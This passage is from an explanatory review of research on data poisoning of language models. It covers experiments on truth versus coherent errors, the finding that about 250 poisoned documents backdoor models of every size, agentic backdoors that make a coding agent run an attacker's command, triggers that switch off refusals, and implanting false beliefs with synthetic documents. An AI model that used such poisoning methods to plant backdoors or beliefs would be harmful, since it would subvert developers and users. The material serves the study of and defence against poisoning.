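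| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 |

The model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability when the alternative was a random error. This preference is real but modest, and the pairwise figure of 77.6% makes it look three times as far above 50%. Smaller models showed no measurable preference on this corpus.

The very low shares of the smallest models don't mean they preferred errors, because a weak model spreads probability over answers it has never seen, and the measure counts all of these as errors. On a related corpus with no errors, where the ideal score is 100%, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored 64.1% and one with 86 million scored 99.7%. This spread could hide a small preference for right answers in the small models. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once and was either right or wrong, supports this possibility, since the share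 there was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million. The size at which the preference appears therefore depends on the corpus.

The preference for right answers also persisted when errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model scored 36.1%.

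No model preferred the right answer when the errors followed a coherent rule. The models chose the right answer in 43.5 to 48.8% of comparisons, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have a higher probability. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3%. The models' preference depended on how often each rule appeared in the corpus. The smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the corpus followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

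Krestnikov also had the models solve problems themselves and give their most probable answer. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Part of this gap probably comes from the same voting effect as in the chess experiment, because random errors divide their half of the probability among many answers instead of concentrating it on one, as a coherent rule does.

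### The compression hypothesis and its two failed tests

Krestnikov's original explanation was that the truth takes less space to describe. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best account of some data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

Here $L(M)$ is the length of the rules and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of everything the rules leave unexplained. The idea suits language models because their training loss is a code length. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, the answer's code length is $-\log p$, so lowering the loss compresses the corpus.

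The rules of algebra are short and cover all 5,000 right answers. Random errors follow no rule, so a learner has to record each one separately. A single false rule is about as short as the true one and covers just as many answers. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model should favor right answers over random errors but not over errors that follow one false rule, which is what happened at 86 million parameters. It also predicts that the longer a false system's description is, the more strongly the model should favor right answers over it. Krestnikov tested this second prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

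The first increased the number of false rules. Each problem in the corpus followed one of $N$ rules chosen at random, so the learner had to store both the rules and the choice made for every problem. In pairwise tests, the right answer's success rate rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. This was the main evidence in the first version of the paper, from March 2026. Measured against all possible errors, though, the right answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Two false rules split the same probability between two wrong answers, which raised the right answer's success rate in pairwise tests without making it more likely overall.

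The second test kept a single false rule and made it longer. The wrong result of multiplying $a$ by $b$ was

$$a \cdot b + T\big[\,|a| \bmod L\,\big]$$

where $T$ is a list of $L$ fixed numbers to add. If $L$ is 4 and $a$ is 14, the remainder is 2, which picks out one of the four. As $L$ rose from 1 to 64, the share against the one error in the corpus climbed from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters, just as the hypothesis predicted. The share against all the errors the rule could produce went from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't fully learned the list spreads its probability over the entries, and the narrower measure again counted the spread as a preference for the truth. Krestnikov withdrew both tests as evidence and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, with no claim to have measured it.

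The second test also produced an exception. With $L=1$, the false rule adds the same number to every product, so it is as consistent as a rule can be. Yet the right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and neither length nor splitting can explain this. The rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested account of why that would matter. If the false rule lost because it is the true rule plus an extra step, as the compression hypothesis would suggest, the longer lists should have lost by more. Nobody yet knows which properties let a consistent false rule do as well as the true one.

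### Errors the model can predict

In a more informative third experiment, Krestnikov scored every model against the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem and changed only the method of choosing which error appeared in the corpus. In one version the choice was random, and in another it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict the error.

At 474 million parameters, the right answer's share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when it was learnable, with 50% meaning no preference. Krestnikov found a similar drop at every size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The share was about 49% when the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, and stayed near 55% when the choice followed a fixed formula that the models never learned. The outcome therefore depended on whether the model could predict the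 error, and a rule that was too hard to learn had about the same effect as a random choice.

This result doesn't show that the models came to favor the false system, because the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the rule selected. Combining the averages gives rough estimates of 43% for the right answer, 23% for the selected error and a third for errors that the rule would not have chosen. Greater uncertainty about arithmetic in general could produce the same pattern, and the saved results can't separate the two explanations. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

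Krestnikov then tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the coherent version, each name had the same replacement throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". In the random version, each name was replaced with a random one of the same type. Models of up to 86 million parameters chose the true paragraph over the coherently altered one in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. They chose it over the randomly altered one in about 70% of pairs, but this is very weak evidence of a preference for truth. The altered names could combine in so many ways that even a model without that preference would choose the true paragraph almost every time.

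An attempt to count all the alternatives also failed. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible substitutes, and a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia assigned the true name a probability of only 5.6%. Therefore, only the result for coherent errors carries over from mathematics to prose. If two versions of a text are equally common and consistent, training on these paragraphs alone gives a model no basis for assigning a higher probability to the one about Paris and France than to the one about Tokyo and Japan.

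### Models that already know something

These results come from a preprint by a single author, who has withdrawn three claims from its first version: that the preference grows with the length of the false system, that it exists at every model size, and that coherent errors beat the truth. The withdrawals are a reason for caution, though the remaining claims have survived tests that could have refuted them. Others can check the code and the results of individual runs, which are public. The network's design may also matter. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored 51.2% against random errors, barely above chance, while a newer design of almost the same size scored 56.8%.

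Within those limits, the experiments are good evidence about the training loss. In terms of the contamination model, the poison rate is fixed at 50% and only the structure of the poison varies. If the loss favoured truth as such, the models should have preferred correct answers even when the errors were coherent, and in nearly every version they didn't. These results are enough to reject the general claim that training on contradictory text leads a model to the truth.

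Krestnikov's experiment is much weaker evidence about a system such as Claude or ChatGPT, because his models were trained on the true and false rules at the same time and equally often, with nothing else to compare them against. A large model has already been trained on correct multiplication in many textbooks, programs and receipts before it is trained on a false rule, and the false rule conflicts with all of them.

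There are hints that such connections help. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model that learned to separate true statements from false ones because true statements in its corpus tended to occur together, and telling the two kinds apart lowered the loss. In one of Krestnikov's side experiments, problems with coherent errors also included a check against another area of mathematics. At 86 million parameters, the right answer won 60.5% of pairwise comparisons with the checks and 51.4% without them. Krestnikov didn't measure this on the stricter score, so the gain may be partly an artefact.

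A false rule may therefore be easier to resist than these experiments suggest if it contradicts much of a model's other training data. But a large model has little other data relevant to claims about obscure people and events, so on those claims it is in much the same position as Krestnikov's small models.

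## Poisoning experiments, and whether larger models resist better

A large model's training data may contain little about an obscure person but normally contain nothing about a backdoor trigger, so experiments with triggers show how poison works when no clean data are relevant to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published by Souly, Rando and colleagues in October 2025, reports the largest of these experiments, which produced Anthropic's figure of 250 documents.

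### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a given amount of computing power. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran every setting three times.

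They measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity. Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. The attack did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

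The extra runs are the best evidence that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Models with 600 million parameters began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether they were trained on half the usual amount of clean text, the usual amount or twice as much.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Poisoned examples had somewhat less effect when they shared a weight update, so the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on the poison. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,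 a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result.

Model size made a small difference near the threshold. In Anthropic's curves for 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model was the last to respond to the trigger and ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. The two largest started to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so they seem to have needed somewhat fewer than the smallest, even though they were trained on far more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four sizes overlap.

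Anthropic describes the gibberish behaviour as low-stakes. It says nobody yet knows whether the result holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to install. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they trained the poisoned Pythia models further, only on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened.

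### Why more clean text need not dilute a backdoor

We might expect a bigger corpus to drown out a fixed amount of poison. Whether it does depends on how often the cue appears in clean text. Suppose that $m$ clean passages contain some cue, that $k$ of them continue in a certain way, and that $n$ poisoned passages contain the cue and all continue that way. A model that learns the proportions gives this continuation a probability of

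$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{k+n}{m+n}$$

In the earlier broken mirror example, 20% of clean passages continue with bad luck. Adding 250 poisoned passages raises the probability of bad luck from 0.2 to 0.36 if the corpus has 1,000 clean passages about broken mirrors, but only to 0.21 if it has 20,000. Clean text does dilute the poison in this case.

For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, $m$ and $k$ are both zero, and the probability is 250/250, or 1. Adding more clean text doesn't change this, because none of it contains the trigger. In Halder and colleagues' theory, the clean loss is flat in the direction that the poison moves the weights, so training on clean text doesn't move them back. Their power law for overall damage does depend on the poison rate, but that damage is measured on ordinary text, where a working backdoor may have little effect.

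The formula describes an ideal learner that keeps separate statistics for every cue. Real models use the same weights for many kinds of text, so training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in that text, as happened with Pythia. The formula also gives a probability of 1 after a single poisoned document, but 100 were not enough to implant the backdoor.

The fine-tuning experiment with Llama fits the same explanation. The clean data included as many harmful requests as the poisoned data, but without the trigger and each followed by a refusal. Training on them taught the model to refuse when the trigger was absent, which is what an attacker would want.

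The result about absolute numbers therefore shouldn't be extended to all poison. The effect of a planted claim depends mainly on the share of poison among passages on the same subject. There is a great deal of clean text about a famous river, so 250 documents containing a false claim about it might achieve little. There may be almost no clean text about a village council, in which case a false claim about it would work much like a trigger. A developer's filters might still catch 250 such documents.

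### Poison that makes no claim

Gibberish contains no claims, so it is an odd test of understanding. It follows every occurrence of the trigger in the training data, so a model that learns to expect it there is predicting that data correctly. A human expert who had to guess the next word of every document would learn the same rule. A model might recognise the poisoned documents as junk, but that would only help it predict the gibberish.

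The similar results at all four sizes are therefore weak evidence about poisoning with false claims. They do count against the broader hope that more capable models resist every kind of bad data.

The Llama experiment bears more directly on understanding, because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and a chat model of that kind can usually recognise them. The poisoned data taught it to comply with them whenever the trigger was present. However, Souly and colleagues ran this test on only one size of Llama, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would have resisted longer.

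### Planted claims and later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted false claims that needed no trigger. Some gave the wrong answer to factual comparisons, for instance that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and others favoured one product over another. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then gave every model the usual assistant training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

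After assistant training, the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers more than clean models did. When the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas was larger than California, it answered that California was slightly larger and gave a false area for each.

A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not last. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although their output often became incoherent. One likely reason is that the assistant training included many refusals of harmful requests and presumably nothing about the areas of American states. But the refusals didn't contain the trigger either, so the counting argument can't fully explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, after a short pretraining, may have been too weak to answer harmful requests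 coherently. They contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues installed backdoors by fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them.

A knowledgeable reader could reject the planted comparisons, so they test understanding better than gibberish does, but the models had little chance to reject them. A poison rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues used 100 comparisons in all, so each comparison averaged at least a million tokens. The clean text probably contained much less about which of two rivers is longer. The poison was also present from the start of training, before the models had learned any geography that could contradict it.

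Model size made no clear difference to the planted beliefs. Larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that made them repeat the text of their prompt, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up such patterns more readily. The gibberish attack also showed no clear size pattern, even though knowledge of the world could not have helped a model resist it. The result for planted beliefs is therefore not good evidence that larger models picked up the false beliefs more readily but their better knowledge of the world cancelled this out.

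*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour, a backdoor that led a model working as a software agent to run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived a full course of later training on clean data, and it was more effective in larger models. In the strongest setting, it succeeded 13.1% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

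These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so an agent that ran it in 8% of its attempts on every prompt would score about 93%. The increase with size is still hard to dismiss, since Hu and colleagues found it in all their settings. They also trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for all sizes.

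This seems to conflict with the near-constant results of Souly and colleagues, but the two groups measured at different stages. Souly and colleagues tested their models during and right after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues reported their main results after all the later training. Size might affect whether a model keeps a backdoor much more than whether it acquires one. Hu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

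### Comparing sizes under poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so researchers have been able to compare more and larger models. The early comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues tested poisoning on three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 trained the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The researchers tested the models on negative texts from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. The smallest model labeled about 40% of these texts positive, and the two larger models labeled nearly all of them positive. Poisoned examples with correct labels also worked, producing an error rate of 55.6%, but the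 rate was only 24.8% in the smallest model.

The same method also made the models treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as praise. Any reader of English can tell from the words alone that the phrase is an insult, and the models had presumably seen each of those words many times in pretraining. This is one of the clearest cases of poison overriding something a model could already interpret.

The size trend reversed in an experiment meant to make the models fail at every kind of task. When the trigger phrase was present, the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points on average and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0. Affected models often produced a single character or stopped immediately, though the training examples had not shown either behavior. Perhaps the James Bond poison taught a simple rule that larger models readily extended to new tasks, while the other poison mostly caused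 a breakdown that larger models withstood better. This is only a guess, because it rests on three model sizes and one experiment of each kind.

Bowen and colleagues set out in 2024 to settle the question with 24 models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned, and went through the data five times. Since every model had the same dataset, size was not mixed up with the amount of clean data. One kind of poison consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, and the other two were the biased answers about Joe Biden and the code backdoor with the year as its trigger. The researchers scored the unwanted behaviour before and after training and fitted the difference to the number of parameters $N$:

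$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N + \text{effect of the poison rate}$$

Each model series $s$ has its own starting level $\alpha_s$, so $\beta$ compares large and small members of the same series. A positive $\beta$ means larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the code backdoor, $\beta$ was 0.024, which was not significant.

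In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, the larger models learned less political bias, and probably less compliance with harmful requests, than the smaller ones. The evidence on whether they also resisted the backdoor better was close to even. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison, since it did worse than other models of its size. Without Gemma 2, the increase in susceptibility with size is statistically significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes. But dropping a series because its results differ from the rest is risky, and if the exception is real, studying it might show how to build large models that resist poisoning better.

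For harmful requests, part of the increase with size may also reflect the larger models' general competence. An answer scored higher if it was specific and convincing as well as compliant, so if two models complied equally often, the larger one could still score higher because it wrote better answers.

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned a different kind of data, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They tested two kinds of backdoor on 22 models. When the trigger appeared, one kind made a model mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, and the other made its answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. For each model series tested at more than one size, the table gives the average effect in the smallest and largest models, in percentage points for mentions and in points on an automatic grader's scale for answer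 quality.

| Series | Parameters | Extra mentions, smallest and largest | Loss of quality, smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 billion | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 and 9 billion | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 and 14 billion | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
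| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 and 32 billion | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |

Fu and colleagues call the effect of size mixed. This is true for mentions, where the larger model was more vulnerable in three series and less vulnerable in the other three. These figures are also noisy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the poison raised mentions of Trump by 47 points and mentions of immigration by less than one, so a difference between two sizes may mean little.

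The larger model lost more quality in all six series, including Gemma 2. This agrees with the main trend in Bowen and colleagues' results, but the larger loss may simply reflect that a better model has more quality to lose.

Truthfulness and honesty fell much less than helpfulness. In the largest Qwen 2.5 model, for example, helpfulness fell by 55.8 points, truthfulness by 20.1 and honesty by 10.5. The comparison between sizes doesn't support reading this gap as a sign that models resist learning to say false things, because the smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost only 1.9 points of truthfulness. The example pairs may also have differed more in helpfulness than in truthfulness, which would have made the poison for truthfulness weaker.

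Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of the chosen name rose exponentially with the poison rate. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplied mentions of Tesla by about 2.6 in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, and by about 4.2 in Llama 3 8B. The results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because both rose together when the researchers poisoned different fractions of the same dataset.

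One of their experiments suggests that understanding can extend the reach of a backdoor. They trained models to give worse answers when the prompt stated the year as 2024 or 2025, and normal answers for 2022 and 2023, then tested them on years that were not in the training data. Llama 3 8B scored about 27 for helpfulness in the poisoned years, 28 in 2026 and 32 in 2027, but about 63 in 2020 and 2021. Extending the backdoor to later years but not earlier ones required some grasp of the order of years, because a system that treated each year as an arbitrary string would have had no basis for treating 2026 differently from 2021.

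Newer results show no simple trend with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, covers sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that turned off refusals was weak in models of up to 4 billion parameters and worked in 72 to 82% of cases at 8 and 12 billion, although some of those models already complied fairly often without the trigger. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked nearly every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion. It succeeded in only 2 to 15% of cases with Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to the loss of refusals. A third backdoor, which changed the sentiment of answers, worked at 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Models apparently do not have a single, general level of resistance to poisoning.

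### Separating understanding from learning speed

Even a perfectly consistent size trend would not show how understanding affects robustness, because larger models also learn faster. If they absorb more poison, recognising the poison may not help, or it may help too little to offset the faster learning. Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training may also be easier to remove from larger models, and propose testing this by checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for benign behaviour.

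For false claims, the comparison would need harmless new information as a control. Let $n_{\text{false}}$ be the number of training examples after which a model asserts a claim that it recognised as false beforehand, and $n_{\text{new}}$ the number it needs for an invented but harmless claim that it had no reason to doubt. The useful quantity is their ratio at each model size $N$:

$$r(N) = \frac{n_{\text{false}}(N)}{n_{\text{new}}(N)}$$

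Suppose a small model needs 400 examples for either kind of claim, so its ratio is 1. A large model needs 100 examples for the harmless claim and 200 for the false one, so its ratio is 2. The large model is easier to poison, because it needs only 200 false examples rather than 400, but recognising the falsehood has doubled the number it needs. If the large model needed 100 examples for both claims, its ratio would be 1 and recognition would have given no protection. Counting only the examples of the false claim would show that the larger model was more vulnerable in both cases, but not whether recognition had given it any protection.

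The two kinds of claim would have to match in length, style and number of rewordings. They should also start with about the same probability, because a model takes longer to learn a statement it finds very unlikely. An invented eight-digit catalogue number for a dwarf planet is a suitable control, because any particular number is extremely unlikely without being recognisably false. Before training, the experimenters would also have to test which claims each model recognises as false, rather than assume that a larger model recognises them.

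One result from Wan and colleagues resembles this comparison. After two passes through the data, their 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was only 4.5% below its level after ten passes. The poison had caused 21.4% of the possible misclassifications by then, compared with 92.8% after ten passes. The model learned the ordinary tasks much sooner than the poison. But there were far more ordinary examples, and the researchers attribute the delay to the poisoned examples being outliers, an explanation that doesn't require the model to recognise them as wrong.

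Backdoors could serve as a further control because they contain no falsehood to recognise. If susceptibility to backdoors rose steeply with size in some series of models, while susceptibility to recognisable falsehoods rose slowly or not at all, that would be evidence that recognition helps. Training after the poisoning would have to be the same in both cases, since size may affect how well a model retains the poison as well as how fast it learns it.

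Experimenters could also keep size constant and vary only what the model has learned. They would pretrain two models on the same amount of text, but in one model's corpus they would replace the text about one subject, say the geography of rivers, with text about something else. They would then fine-tune both models on the same false claims about rivers, and on harmless new claims about another subject to check that the two learn equally fast. If the model that had learned about rivers needed more examples before it reproduced the false claims, that earlier learning would be the likely cause.

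## Telling a model during training that a text is false or its source unreliable

A model that knows nothing about a subject could still discount a false text about it if the text came with a warning, such as a note saying the contents are invented or the name of a source that has been wrong before. Human readers use both kinds of warning. Models in training have made some use of a source's record of accuracy, but explicit notes have had surprisingly little effect.

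### A source with a track record

The best evidence that such a cue can protect a model comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on definitions that gave famous people meaningless aliases. Each definition carried one of two source tags, which were random strings. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. The model also trained on questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition and question was a separate training example, so the model could use a definition to answer a question only by storing it in its weights.

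In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might link abc to Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. Relying on definitions with the reliable tag helped the model predict the answers, while relying on those with the unreliable tag made its predictions worse.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for other people, some with each tag. Without questions, the loss no longer rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, and the model's answers agreed with the definitions more often when the definitions had carried the reliable tag.

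The training loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well. But it used one kind more when it answered questions. Understanding can protect a model from poisoned data only if the model can learn to predict statements equally well and still rely on some more than others.

The researchers call the differences "small but significant" and present them in graphs. They ran the main experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so no quirk of a particular string can explain the result. The gap between the tags was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. When each tag came with as many wrong definitions as right ones, the model stopped treating the tags differently. The effect also appeared, though weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch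 on a similar task with numbers, so it doesn't require anything learned from the web.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This is one of the few signs that more capable models are better at discounting unreliable sources. But the test favours them, because a model can detect that a definition conflicts with the answers only if it has already learned that Socrates never lived in the UK.

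A model can also learn falsehoods from a source with a good record. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on that tag's false definitions than on true ones from the unreliable source. This would benefit an attacker who got text into a trusted source. A source with no record may also have a strong influence. On the direct question about names, definitions with a third tag, which was absent from the first stage, influenced the model more than those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this result, and it reversed when they merged the two stages into one.

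They suspect that the first stage changes how far the effect of each weight update spreads. To check, they compared the gradient of the loss on a definition with the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias:

$$\cos(g_{\text{def}}, g_{\text{QA}}) = \frac{g_{\text{def}} \cdot g_{\text{QA}}}{\lVert g_{\text{def}}\rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{QA}}\rVert}$$

If this number is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on the definition also lowers the loss on the answer. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the number was higher for those with the reliable tag. In Halder and colleagues' theory, poison affects the weights only through its gradient, and here the tag had changed the gradient. Nobody yet knows why ordinary training has this effect.

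The researchers also tried putting each definition in the input next to its question. The model then learned to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag, including new ones. It discounted bad statements far better when they were in its input than when it had to store them in its weights, even though the cue was the same and the data were similar.

### Guessing who is speaking

Web pages don't carry tags, so a model would have to infer what kind of writer produced them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this. They propose that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to group these writers into a "persona". In their view, the model then continues a text to match the persona it has inferred.

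The first experiment tested whether Alpaca, an early chat model, showed signs of having adopted a persona before it answered. A simple classifier used the model's internal state after a TruthfulQA question to predict whether its answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance but far from dependable.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on four-fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of the original model's answers as truthful, compared with 74% after training on true answers and 10% after training on false ones. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. The researchers caution that TruthfulQA has superficial patterns, since "no" is often the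 right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%.

If personas explain these results, they can spread the effects of poisoned data as well as limit them. Training on false answers to about 650 questions made the model less truthful on subjects the questions didn't cover.

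To see what a model needs to form a persona, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations by simulated writers. The equations used four operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so that 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. In one corpus, the writers who used all four operators were either always truthful or always untruthful. When a writer had used only three, the model extended that writer's habits to the fourth, giving true answers for a truthful writer and false ones for an untruthful writer. In the other corpus, each writer was truthful about some operators and not others. The model did not learn a general pattern from this corpus, and it gave false answers even for the most truthful of the writers who had used only three operators.

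A model can therefore judge a source on a new subject only if reliability carries over from one subject to another, and on the web it doesn't always. The small models also had an easier task, because a label identified the writer of every equation.

A more direct test with realistic documents found little sign that models consider who the source is. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that all supported one false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They usually mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some versions of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, some cited invented ones, and some cited none, and the model believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened belief somewhat, but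 it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

### Documents that carry a warning

An explicit statement that a text is false should be much easier for a model to use than a guess about the speaker. The tag researchers ran a limited test of this by replacing their random strings with "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model's answers showed that it had learned the "is" statements better. When they asked about facts such as the country where the person had lived, the phrase used in the definition made no difference.

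In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested much stronger wording. He trained Qwen3-8B on documents with warnings before and after the text that everything in the text was untrue and that no reader should take it as fact. One set of about 10,000 documents reported that Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Penman also ran 74 much shorter tests on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, with six short texts about each. He then asked the models about the claims without any warning in the input. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the claim as false.

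| Training documents | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| With warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The average is about 9% with warnings and 15% without. The figure for the dentist without warnings is uncertain by 20 points either way, so the table doesn't show that warnings do harm, but it also gives no evidence that they help. A Bayesian reader would learn nothing about Sheeran from a document labeled as invented.

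Penman took the two long sets of documents from Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect "Negation Neglect" earlier in 2026. Penman notes that models have no trouble following the warning when the same kind of document and warning are in the input, so their reading ability is not the problem.

Slocum and colleagues had found much the same with a larger model. They began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. Yet when the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warning and called the contents false.

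Other signs that the documents were false protected the model no better. The original Llama model rated many of the unmarked documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. In another test, Slocum and colleagues first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the technique they were using on it, and it still came to believe the false claims just as strongly.

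Real attackers don't label their documents as false, so the models in these experiments had far more help than they would in practice. A model that makes so little use of a plain statement at the top of the page during training is unlikely to benefit much from subtler hints.

Slocum and colleagues did find one framing that worked. They trained the model on chats that began with an instruction listing the claims as false and telling the model to pretend that they were true. When they removed the instruction before testing, the model no longer treated any of the claims as true. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents gave only partial protection. They suggest that the instruction lets training change how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers. Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to bad behaviour, using a training instruction that asks for an unwanted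 trait so that the model shows less of it later.

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

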